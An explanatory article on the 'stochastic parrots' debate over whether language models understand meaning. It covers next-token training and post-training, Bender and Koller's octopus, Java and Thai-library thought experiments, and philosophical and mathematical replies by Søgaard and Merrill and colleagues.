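# The stochastic parrots position and the denial that language models understand, 2020 to 2026

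## How language models are trained and what "understanding" can mean

The stochastic parrots position is the view that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assemble words by probability and understand nothing of what they produce. The linguist Emily Bender and several co-authors have argued for it since 2020, and its name comes from a phrase in a 2021 paper. Opponents hold that no system could predict human writing so well without some grasp of what it is about. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still describe the field as "deeply divided" and add that the disagreement is partly about terminology.

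### Predicting the next token

Developers begin by training a neural network on text alone. They gather trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, books and code, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it.

During training, a network might receive the first six words of "She put the kettle on the stove" and assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.40 to "stove", 0.15 to "table" and almost zero to "moon". The next token in the text is "stove", so the training procedure calculates a penalty of minus the natural logarithm of 0.40, about 0.92. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "stove" slightly more probable. Raising the probability to 0.45 would reduce the penalty to 0.80. Over a whole corpus, in the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the procedure maximises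 the sum of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. To write, the trained network draws a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The critics start from the fact that the penalty depends only on which tokens follow which, not on the objects the text describes, pictures of them, or what anyone wants. Their opponents emphasize how much a network has to get right to keep the penalty low across everything people write, including the last line of a sum and the last chapter of a detective story. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that "to predict the next word accurately, you have to understand the sentence", according to the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*.

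### What developers added afterwards

Training only on text prediction produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 405B by training that base model further, which is called post-training. Tülu gave only the president's name and dates in office.

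Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. People write questions with good answers, or have a stronger model write them, and the network is again trained to predict the next token, now on this much smaller collection. By 2020 researchers routinely fine-tuned models for single tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Fine-tuning models to follow all kinds of instructions became common only after 2022.

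In the next stage of training, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human ratings to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters compared different answers to the same prompt. A second network learned from these comparisons, which by Lambert's account covered about 33,000 prompts, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The main network then answered about 31,000 prompts, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective usually includes a term that keeps the network close to its starting point, because a network that maximises the score without limit can end up producing text that scores well but is useless. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Lambert says that from late 2023 a developer needed some training on preferences to release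 a good model.

When a program can check an answer, developers don't need raters. For example, the network attempts 17 × 24 several times, a simple program compares each result with 408, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, along with the intermediate steps that led to them. Nobody has to write those steps in advance. Lambert and his colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in autumn 2024. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training standard for mathematics and code. For R1, DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours on it, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used on the underlying text prediction, and reinforcement learning's share of training has grown since.

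Image input and tool use changed what goes into the network and what its output can do. A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text. It typically cuts a picture into patches and converts them into the same kind of internal numbers it uses for tokens. OpenAI's and Google's main models gained this ability in 2023, and Anthropic's and Meta's in 2024. For tool use, developers add training examples in which the right continuation is a search query or code. A surrounding program runs the query or code and feeds the result back to the model, mostly as text. Chat products offered tool use from 2023, and long chains of such actions became common in 2025.

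The argument that opened the dispute covers only the text-prediction stage. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define a language model as "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". They exempt systems that developers train further on reading-comprehension questions, because such data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, which is information beyond the text itself. The argument as written therefore does not apply to any major chatbot of 2026.

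Whether a chatbot falls outside the spirit of the 2020 argument depends on what post-training does. A 2023 paper on a model called LIMA proposed that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from text prediction, and that the later stages mostly teach a format. If that is right, the 2020 argument still applies to most of what a chatbot can do. Lambert thinks the proposal is wrong, and more clearly so now that a large share of training uses rewards for checkable answers. Van Duijn and colleagues consider the question open.

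### Form, reference, intent and grounding

Suppose a host says "It's cold in here" to a guest sitting by an open window. The *form* is the string of sounds, or marks on paper, or bytes in a computer. The *conventional meaning* is the meaning the sentence has every time it is used, roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. The *communicative intent* is what this host wants to get across on this occasion, probably that the guest should shut the window. *Reference* is the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "here" and that room.

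Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand is to get from e to i, and the listener relies heavily on the situation and on guesses about the speaker's state of mind to do so. An intent always concerns something outside language, but they allow this to be something non-physical, such as a bank account, a computer file system or a purely imaginary world. This matters for mathematics and programming, which deal with things that cannot be seen or touched.

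*Grounding* is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the world. For the guest, it includes eyesight, a draught on the neck and years of dealing with windows. A network that has received only text has none of these, and the dispute is over whether anything else could connect it to the world. The definition of M already favours those who doubt it, because it places one member of every pair outside language. Anyone who accepts the definition has therefore granted that text contains only the other member.

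### Three senses of "understand"

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether these models understand language "and if so in what sense". Participants in the debate use "understand" in at least three senses.

In the plainest sense, a system understands English to the extent that it answers questions and follows instructions as a competent reader would. The British mathematician Alan Turing took this view in 1950. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael 2020) recounts that Turing thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and differs from skill to skill.

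Such tests can underestimate or overestimate understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she has misread the question. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, scored well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers balanced the test so that words such as "not" no longer hinted at the right answer.

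In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made the classic case against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of limited length and looks each one up. The machine would pass Turing's test with no intelligence at all, so Block concluded that how a system arrives at its answers matters as well as the answers. Nobody could build so large a table, but Block was arguing about what the word "intelligent" means.

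Understanding can also mean having internal states that represent things in the world. In this sense, a system understands "the kettle is on the stove" if it has a state that represents the kettle being on the stove and uses that state to produce a reply. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described an obstacle to this kind of understanding, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every entry leads only to more unknown symbols. At some point, symbols must connect to something else, such as perception. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) extends this concern to language models, arguing that statistical regularities in text shape their outputs without any causal contact with the things described.

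Researchers can look for such states by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity to see whether the output changes accordingly, because a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the output. Even if the output changes as expected, the result is open to dispute, since a state may match the kettle's position without, on a strict view, referring to the kettle.

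The most demanding sense of "understanding" requires intentions or experience. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, concerns roughly this sense. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. His answers are fluent, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for understanding.

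*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) bases its argument on intention rather than experience. Many expressions have several possible meanings, and the paper holds that only the speaker's intention determines which one is meant on a given occasion. It claims that language models have no such intentions and concludes that their outputs have no meaning, however useful people find them. Intention and experience are separate requirements, since a system might have goals but feel nothing. Bender and Koller's definition of understanding requires only that the listener recover what the speaker intended, and does not mention feeling.

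### The critics and their three claims

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who works in computational linguistics. Alexander Koller, her co-author in 2020, is a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are computer scientists who together led Google's research team on the ethics of AI when they worked on the 2021 paper. Angelina McMillan-Major, its other named author, was then a doctoral student in linguistics at Washington. In slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also names Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators. Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender, is a sociologist who once worked in the same Google team. She is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after her disputed exit from Google.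 Koller did not co-write the 2021 paper or *The AI Con*, so claims that appear only in those works should not be attributed to him.

Their writings contain three claims that need separate names, because different evidence bears on each.

The *performance claim* is the prediction that a system trained only on text will fail certain tasks. Bender and Koller write that it "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and they illustrate this with a story about an octopus that eavesdrops on two English speakers. Searle, by contrast, assumes that the man in the Chinese room answers perfectly. Test results can count for or against the performance claim, but they cannot easily refute it. As Michael points out, the claim is only that some revealing test exists, and no finite list of passes can rule that out.

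Bender and Koller's *learning claim* is that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way ...". They call this a priori because they base it on reasoning about what text contains, so adding more text makes no difference. They also use the claim to explain the failures they predict, which they attribute to the system's inability to connect its words to the world. If a text-only system passed every test anyone could devise, a defender would have to give up either the learning claim or the inference from it to failure.

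The *description claim* is that language models produce text without understanding or intent, however good the text is. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, "Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent". A high test score does not contradict this claim, which already allows for excellent text. Evidence about a model's internal states could count against it, if combined with an argument that such states amount to understanding or intent.

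*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) based its denial partly on training, arguing that the data had never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine had no ability to do so. At that time, language models were trained almost entirely to predict text. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a hostile commentary, quotes Bender and Hanna's 2025 claim that the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". By then, the training of leading chatbots also included fine-tuning, human ratings and rewards for checkable answers, and many of them accepted images.

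## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Before Bender and Koller wrote their 2020 paper, Bender had been arguing on Twitter with researchers who said that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language. In Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, a podcast interview recorded after the parrots paper came out, she said that she and Koller had hoped the 2020 paper would settle the matter, but that people still wanted to argue with her about it. Both accepted findings that BERT had picked up a good deal of English grammar, and they thought large models might well become components of a machine that did understand. But they denied that predicting text could, by itself, teach a model meaning.

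### Meaning as a set of pairs

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. The product E × I contains every pairing of an expression with an intent, including "Open the window!" paired with a wish to know when Malala Yousafzai was born. M excludes such absurd pairs.

A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. Linguists disagree about what conventional meanings are, and Bender and Koller take no side. They assume only that each s has an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. C therefore connects expressions to something outside language, as M does, so a learner with no access to anything outside language cannot avoid the problem by learning only conventional meaning.

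A speaker starts with an intent i and picks an expression e whose conventional meaning s suits it. To understand e, the listener uses knowledge of the language to get from e to s, then guesses i from s. One of the paper's examples, borrowed from Herbert Clark, is "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." A listener who knows English can recognize the name of a French emperor, but has to work out that the speaker means posing with a hand inside a coat flap. Because i is an intent and not a fact, a listener can also understand a lie.

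The definition excludes a network that only turns sentences into diagrams of who did what to whom. Bender and Koller regard such diagrams as a deeper kind of syntax, which a system might well learn from form. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, told Weil for *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023) that requiring a link to the world was "a narrow position".

### The octopus on the cable

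Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable and listens for as long as he likes. He starts with no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy, and he notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can replace one another. He has never seen the islands, so if someone showed him a coconut and a mango, he could not tell which was which. One day, out of loneliness, he cuts the cable and answers A as if he were B.

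Bender and Koller make O highly intelligent so that nobody can blame his failures on a lack of intelligence. Bender said on the Gradient Dissent podcast that the animal was originally a dolphin. They switched to an octopus because it was funnier and because a dolphin's surroundings are more like a human's.

At first A wants small talk. In their conference talk, Bender and Koller give the example of a remark about a pretty sunset and a reply about lava lamps. Bender reused the slides in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* (2023). O can probably manage this, because the purpose of such messages is mostly company and a reply only has to fit what came before. Bender and Koller thus concede from the start that a system can hold a fluent conversation using form alone.

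A then invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks how B's attempt went. O cannot build one because he does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He recalls that B often answered messages about ropes and nails with praise, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that the reply seems meaningful because A, who knows English and assumes the writer has something to say, supplies an intent that O never had.

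Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Stock praise is no use now, because a good answer has to connect words with actual sticks and bears, which O cannot do. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the Turing test here if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed. They gave GPT-2 the same plea, and none of its replies would have helped her. They also mention in passing that the task takes reasoning and creative thinking. O has plenty of both by stipulation, but GPT-2 did not, so it could have failed for a reason other than missing meaning.

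### Code without outputs and photographs without captions

The octopus needs ingenuity as well as understanding, so Bender and Koller add two simpler cases. They define the meaning i of a Java program e as the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when compiled and run. They write J ⊆ E × I for the relation between programs and their meanings. They then imagine a model of any design, trained for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code shared on GitHub, without access to a compiler or to sample inputs or outputs. After training, the model is asked for the result of running a program. In the University of Washington slides, that program may even come from the training data.

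The other model receives English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. An examiner then shows it a picture of dogs and asks how many are jumping. The examiner might instead say that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", then ask the model to mark the part that is cute.

Both tests are absurdly unfair, as Bender and Koller say. They want the reader to ask why, and they answer that the training data lack what the task requires. In the Java test, the data don't show what the machine is supposed to do with the code.

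The photograph case is less informative than the Java case. It requires a system to link words to pictures when it has never been given such a link. Almost anyone would expect the system to fail, including people who think a model can learn a great deal about words from other words. With Java, both the program and its result are text, so a model could in principle have encountered the connection in its training text. Bender and Koller later had to address that possibility.

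### What small children need

Bender and Koller cite research on language learning to dispute the common belief that children pick up a language just by hearing it. If that belief were true, exposure might be enough for a machine too. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in passing in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Patricia Kuhl reported in 2007 that infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after exposure to Mandarin television or radio.

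Other studies link word learning to joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the object with them, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Toddlers whose carers named whatever the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies. Infants who more often followed an adult's gaze while making sounds at 10 or 11 months understood more words seven or eight months later.

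This evidence fits the argument less well than it first appears to. The Dutch children saw pictures along with the speech on television, so they had more than form and still learned no German. Yet Bender and Koller allow elsewhere that photographs could help a machine learn meaning. Kuhl's infants failed to learn differences between sounds, which are form, and language models learn form easily from exposure alone. The studies suggest that infants need company to learn even the sounds of a language, but a machine that can learn form without company might also learn meaning without it. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody should expect machines to manage what children do not. That is reasonable, but much weaker than the learning claim.

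### The premise that carries the weight

Without the stories, the argument has seven steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. To understand a language, a learner must have learned that relation.
3. The training data of a language model consist of expressions only.
4. Expressions alone, in any quantity, carry too little signal to fix the relation.
5. So a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning (the learning claim).
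6. Some conversations succeed only if the speaker can connect words to the world.
7. So a system trained only on expressions would fail a sufficiently sensitive test (the performance claim).

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. Manning rejects the definitions, but anyone who accepts them still has to be persuaded that expressions carry too little signal.

Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents, through the meaning relation, into form. A tiny language shows why a projection might lose too much. Suppose it has two expressions, e₁ and e₂, and two intents, i₁ and i₂. The meaning relation could be {(e₁, i₁), (e₂, i₂)} or {(e₁, i₂), (e₂, i₁)}. Deleting the intents leaves {e₁, e₂} in both cases, so a learner who sees only the expressions cannot tell which relation produced them.

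Real text contains more information than a bare list because it has order and frequency, which depend on what people wanted to say. Suppose i₁ is a remark about the sunset, i₂ is a cry for help against a bear, and e₁ crosses the cable every evening while e₂ crosses it once. A learner can now choose between the two relations, but only if it already knows that sunsets happen daily and bears rarely appear. Larger vocabularies impose far more constraints of this kind, and "Climbing towards NLU" describes what O has learned as a reflection of the intents and of the meaning relation. But the paper calls it "hopeless" to reconstruct intents from forms without a way to guess at them and test the guesses.

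They illustrate this claim with the octopus, the Java model and the photographs, but they do not prove it. Even if the intents are absent from the data, the claim that nobody could infer them from the data needs further support. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, against the paper, that statisticians often estimate quantities they never observe.

Bender and Koller argue that even a very large volume of text would not be enough, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This is a good argument against a learner who only memorises, but in their own story O also generalises across words that occur in similar contexts.

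### What the paper exempts

Bender and Koller's conclusion is narrower than the slogan "meaning cannot be learned from form" suggests. They exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension questions and say something similar about datasets in which people have labelled one sentence as following from another. They are less sure about "tl;dr", the internet abbreviation that introduces a summary. Researchers had found that GPT-2 would summarise an article if they typed "tl;dr" after it. Bender and Koller write that one could hold that the model finds summaries without understanding the text, or that the cue provides a signal beyond pure form.

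They also welcome training on text combined with perceptual or interactive data, such as photographs, or dialogues with a record of where the listener looked. A system could then learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Bender went further in the Gradient Dissent interview. She said that when a voice assistant such as Siri sets a timer on request, it has understood "to a certain extent", because its training mapped language to something outside language. She also said that GPT-3, which writes fluently but only produces text, "absolutely" did not understand.

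The exemption for unit tests is the hardest to limit. Programmers routinely include short checks in their code, such as a line asserting that square(4) equals 16, and GitHub contains many of them. Each one pairs an input with an output, which is the information the Java model was supposed to lack. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests. They add that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them, and they classify the result as partial grounding. In the slides for their talk, they stipulate that the model has "no understanding of what unit tests mean".

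That stipulation assumes what the case was meant to show. A unit test is ordinary text in the training data, and nobody has to point it out to a model trained to predict the number that comes next. If unit tests count as partial grounding, then some text contains grounding, and step 3 is false for the Java on GitHub. If they count as form, then form contains some information about what programs do. English has rough counterparts to unit tests, such as worked sums and quizzes printed with their answers.

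Abstract worlds, such as a computer's file system, raise a similar difficulty. A file system counts as something outside language, so a command to delete a file has the kind of intent the argument requires. Records of computer use often show each command followed by the computer's response in text, so a model that reads many of them has evidence about the file system as well as the commands. The gap between form and the world outside language is much narrower in such cases than it is for coconuts.

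Bender and Koller concede that BERT probably learned "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning". A network's internal states record which words resemble each other, but Bender and Koller do not accept these states as conventional meanings, because the states lack interpretations, or as intents, because the states would not enable anyone to build a coconut catapult.

### Searle's room and the remark on translation

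The man in Searle's Chinese room starts with a finished rule book. Its origin isn't at issue, and presumably someone who knew Chinese wrote it. Bender told Gradient Dissent that the octopus differs from both Searle's and Turing's thought experiments because O has to learn. Bender and Koller observe that in much recent work, both the finished system and the process of building it have access only to form. They therefore ask whether anyone could produce a good rule book from form alone.

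Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, so no test result can count against his argument. Bender and Koller predict that a text-only system will fail, so one that never failed would count against them. They leave open whether a system that passed would be intelligent.

In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that text alone cannot teach meaning. Their answer, which they call perhaps surprising, is that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding either language.

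Bender and Koller deserve credit for saying, before the results were in, that success at translation would show only that translation does not require understanding. Their claim is plausible, since translation turns one form into another and never requires anyone to identify an actual coconut. But every written test turns one form into another, so a model that gave A excellent advice about the bear would invite the same conclusion about advice. They offer no general rule for telling which tasks require meaning and which only seem to. They do take a position on a few tasks, and in an appendix they argue that simple arithmetic is beyond "any pure LM".

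### The National Library of Thailand

Bender later used a thought experiment that put the reader in the octopus's place. In an early version, she asked Lukas Biewald, the host of Gradient Dissent, whether he could learn Thai in a Thai equivalent of the Library of Congress, with every Thai book he could want but no bilingual dictionary. Biewald thought so, but was unsure where he would start. Bender suggested an illustrated encyclopedia, or a Thai edition of *Curious George* that he might recognise by its cover, but said that either would be "bringing in external things".

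By November 2023 Bender had ruled out those routes. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, she asked her audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or non-Thai text. A visitor could look for recurring sequences of letters and guess that they are grammatical words or endings, or search for a book that is obviously a translation of one she knows well. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

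The library thought experiment involves no impersonation and no bear attack. It therefore drops the claim about performance and keeps the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning, which suited a year when ChatGPT was already holding long conversations. The library also makes the difficulty easier to feel. English speakers automatically see meaning in English text, but a page of Thai gives those who cannot read it some idea of what a network receives.

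But the visitor is much better equipped to learn than O, because she already has a language and a lifetime of experience. One of the routes Bender lists is also still open to her. Suppose she finds a book of 114 chapters that, after a short first chapter, run roughly from longest to shortest. She might guess that it is the Qur'an and, if she knew it well, start matching passages. As Bender would point out, she could do this only because she already remembered the Qur'an. Yet she would have had only the form of the text on the page to identify the book by, and she could then begin to work out the rest of the library.

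Bender accepts that last step. Once a learner has a foothold, she said on Gradient Dissent, "you can build on it". When Biewald objected that he had learned much of his mathematics from words alone, she agreed that people learn through language about things they have never experienced. Even the octopus could have worked out what a catapult does, she said, if he had had a chance to learn English, but he lacked the "initial grounding". His problem was that he had no first link between any word and anything else, not that he had never met a coconut. The argument is strongest when it concerns only that first link. The sources in the library don't settle how small a foothold would suffice, or whether a network could find one in text such as unit tests.

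### What stories of this kind can settle

During the 2020 conference, Bender wrote in an online chat, quoted in *To Dissect an Octopus*, that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what is missing from the octopus's input. Koller made the stronger claim in the same chat that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner who had only form.

A thought experiment suits Bender's purpose because anyone who follows the story can see that a creature could predict the word "coconut" without being able to pick out a coconut. The distinction between these two abilities holds regardless of what later models can do.

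The story cannot test Koller's prediction, because Bender and Koller decide that O fails, and readers agree or not depending on how plausible they find it. The details influence that judgement. Readers picture the chat of two castaways, which contains little about weapons, rather than a library's worth of text that includes manuals on surviving bear attacks. O also has resources that a network lacks, since he has a body, lives among objects that sink and drift, and gets lonely. If he must fail even with these, a network's prospects look worse. But the same resources help him guess what A might want, which makes it less obvious that he must fail. Bender and Koller seem to have had this concern when they gave up the dolphin.

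A single success or failure on the cable also would not show whether O had learned meaning. B might never have heard of bears and might have given useless advice in good faith, and O might have succeeded by luck. How far a large body of text narrows down what its words could mean is a question about information. Answering it requires a proof about what text determines or a test of a learner that has had only text.

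## Philosophical and mathematical replies to the octopus argument

Bender and Koller did not prove that text contains too little information to determine what its words mean. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) thought it far from obvious that foundation models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why the models could not. Since then, some researchers have tried to work out how much information about meaning text contains, while others have rejected the definition of meaning that makes the question important.

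### Three neighbours and their names

Suppose three people live in a row of three houses. A learner can see the people and reads this text: "Ada lives next to Ben. Ben lives next to Cleo. Ada does not live next to Cleo." The learner understands everything in these sentences except the names.

There are six ways to assign the names to the people. Four of them put Ben at one end of the row, which makes at least one sentence false. The other two put Ben in the middle and make all three sentences true. They differ only in which end Ada lives at, so the learner can work out who Ben is but not which of the other two people is Ada. More text about who lives next to whom would not help, because swapping Ada and Cleo leaves every such fact unchanged.

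If the learner is also given "Ada is older than Cleo" and sees that the person on the left is older than the one on the right, Ada must live on the left. But if the learner doesn't know whether "older than" means older or younger, the swap is possible again, with Ada on the right and "older than" meaning younger. If the person in the middle is the oldest of the three, adding "Ben is older than Ada" and "Ben is older than Cleo" rules out the swap, because both sentences would be false if "older than" meant younger. From these three sentences, the learner can work out who is who and which of the two meanings "older than" has.

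Each new kind of fact adds a condition that a mapping from words to things must satisfy, so fewer mappings fit a richer corpus. But the example helps the learner by letting it see the street and by allowing only sensible relations as candidates. If "lives next to" could stand for any relation, three coconuts would fit the text as well as three neighbours, because someone could always define a relation that holds between the right pairs of coconuts. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against the idea that we can learn what the world contains from structure alone.

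### Laying the words over the world

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks real text has enough structure to break nearly all such symmetries. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space, and words with similar uses lie close together. Søgaard (2025) says in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that these layouts are much alike across languages and also resemble the layouts inside networks trained on images. The similarity is in how the points are arranged, not between any single point and the thing its word stands for. If two arrangements have the same irregular shape, a program can lay one over the other.

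He had made the argument in 2023 as a direct reply to the octopus argument, using a story about a radio. The radio listens to talk programmes and learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones. It also has a one-pixel camera, but nobody tells it which word goes with which colour. If the colour words and the colours form the same shape, the radio can match them anyway. He allowed an exception for colours spaced evenly over a sphere. The three neighbours show that a much less perfect symmetry is enough to prevent the match.

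The radio is in nearly the same position as Bender and Koller's model with text and unlabelled photographs. If Søgaard is right, that case does not support their argument. His experiment supports him only in part. He matched BERT to an image-recognition network using a small number of labelled pictures, then tested the match on new ones. For about two thirds of them, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates. That is far above chance, but the labelled pictures supplied the first link between words and things, which Bender says the octopus never had. His best evidence for alignment without labels is that programs have extracted bilingual dictionaries from separate texts in two languages, but Bender and Koller had already classed translation as turning one form into another.

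They could also answer that a model trained only on text has no camera, so although the match may exist, a researcher who has both layouts has to find it. Søgaard concedes part of this. He separates "weak" reference, which links words to some other representation, from "strong" reference, which links them to the world itself, and claims good evidence only for the weak kind. He answers Newman by saying that a network's measure of distance is fixed in advance and that a world model must by definition contain relations people can recognise. This rules out the coconuts, but it also relies on people to judge what counts as a match.

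Unlike a network, the octopus has senses, so he could notice that the word "storm" crosses the cable when the water is rough. Søgaard's argument is therefore stronger against the story than against the claim about machines that the story was meant to support.

### What assertions can reveal

The Java thought experiment had left open whether unit tests could teach a model what code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. They replace unit tests with something more generous, an oracle that the learner may question as often as it likes. For expressions e and e′ in a context κ,

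ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner uses the oracle to build a representation of each expression. The learner succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if a second program without access to the oracle can tell from any two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. Plain arithmetic is strongly transparent because "2+6" is 8 everywhere, but a programming language with variables is not, because the value of "x" depends on an earlier line. For a strongly transparent language, the learner always succeeds. It lists every possible string, shortest first. Given an expression, it queries the oracle about each string in turn until one has the same value, and uses that string's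 position in the list as the representation. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. "2+2" and "3+1" both lead to "4", so they get the same number.

The second theorem describes a family of languages for which no learner can do this. Each language has its own number M, which may be infinite and which the learner does not know. The programs contain a function that checks whether some number n is less than M, and the learner has to work out when the function's result equals "True". Suppose it asks about various values of n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite or 1,001. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it forms the same representations, and for n = 2,000 it will be wrong about one of them. However many questions it asks, its representations will be wrong for some value of M.

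Merrill and colleagues took this to strengthen Bender and Koller's case, but it supports that case less than it seems to. A human programmer given only the oracle's answers would fail too, so the theorem does not distinguish learners that have senses from learners that don't. The failure also depends on n having no limit. If n cannot exceed a known limit N, the learner can find out all it needs about M by binary search, in about log₂ N questions.

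The first theorem doesn't refute Bender and Koller either. It shows that a learner can group expressions that have the same value, but not that the learner can tell what the value is. The learner could put "2+2" and "4" together without knowing that either has anything to do with four coconuts. Merrill and his co-authors accept that, if meaning is a link to objects in the world, an ungrounded system cannot have it in any direct sense. They also say that they have proved nothing about natural languages.

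### Reading entailment off the probabilities

A second proof concerns ordinary sentences and starts from people's reasons for writing them. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) show that entailment can be detected from how often sentences follow one another.

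Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose equal numbers of speakers believe that John has no cats, one cat and two cats. The only sentences are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and each speaker utters two in a row, possibly the same one twice. A speaker who believes John has two cats believes the last two sentences and picks between them at random, so "two cats, a cat" has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, and so does "two cats, two cats". "A cat, two cats" also has probability 1/12, but "a cat, a cat" has 5/12, because speakers who believe he has one cat always say "a cat". For speakers of this kind, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). Anyone who knew these probabilities could therefore work out that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", and not the reverse, without knowing what a cat is.

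People do not pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses speakers who weigh the information a sentence gives a listener against the effort of saying it. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation in roughly these terms. Writing $ for the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Informally, saying y after x is then as pointless as saying y twice. The paper presented this as an exact test, but an erratum reports that the equation can also hold for rare pairs that nearly contradict each other. A more general theorem assumes only that a difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. Under that assumption, a method for recovering entailment exists, but the proof does not give it, and it may be impossible for any computer to carry out.

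All of this assumes a model whose probabilities are exactly right. If the probabilities were estimated by counting sentences in a body of text, testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A network can generalise beyond the sentences it was trained on, but the test relies on the probability of a sentence immediately followed by itself. People very rarely write such repetitions, so training does little to make the network's estimate of that probability accurate.

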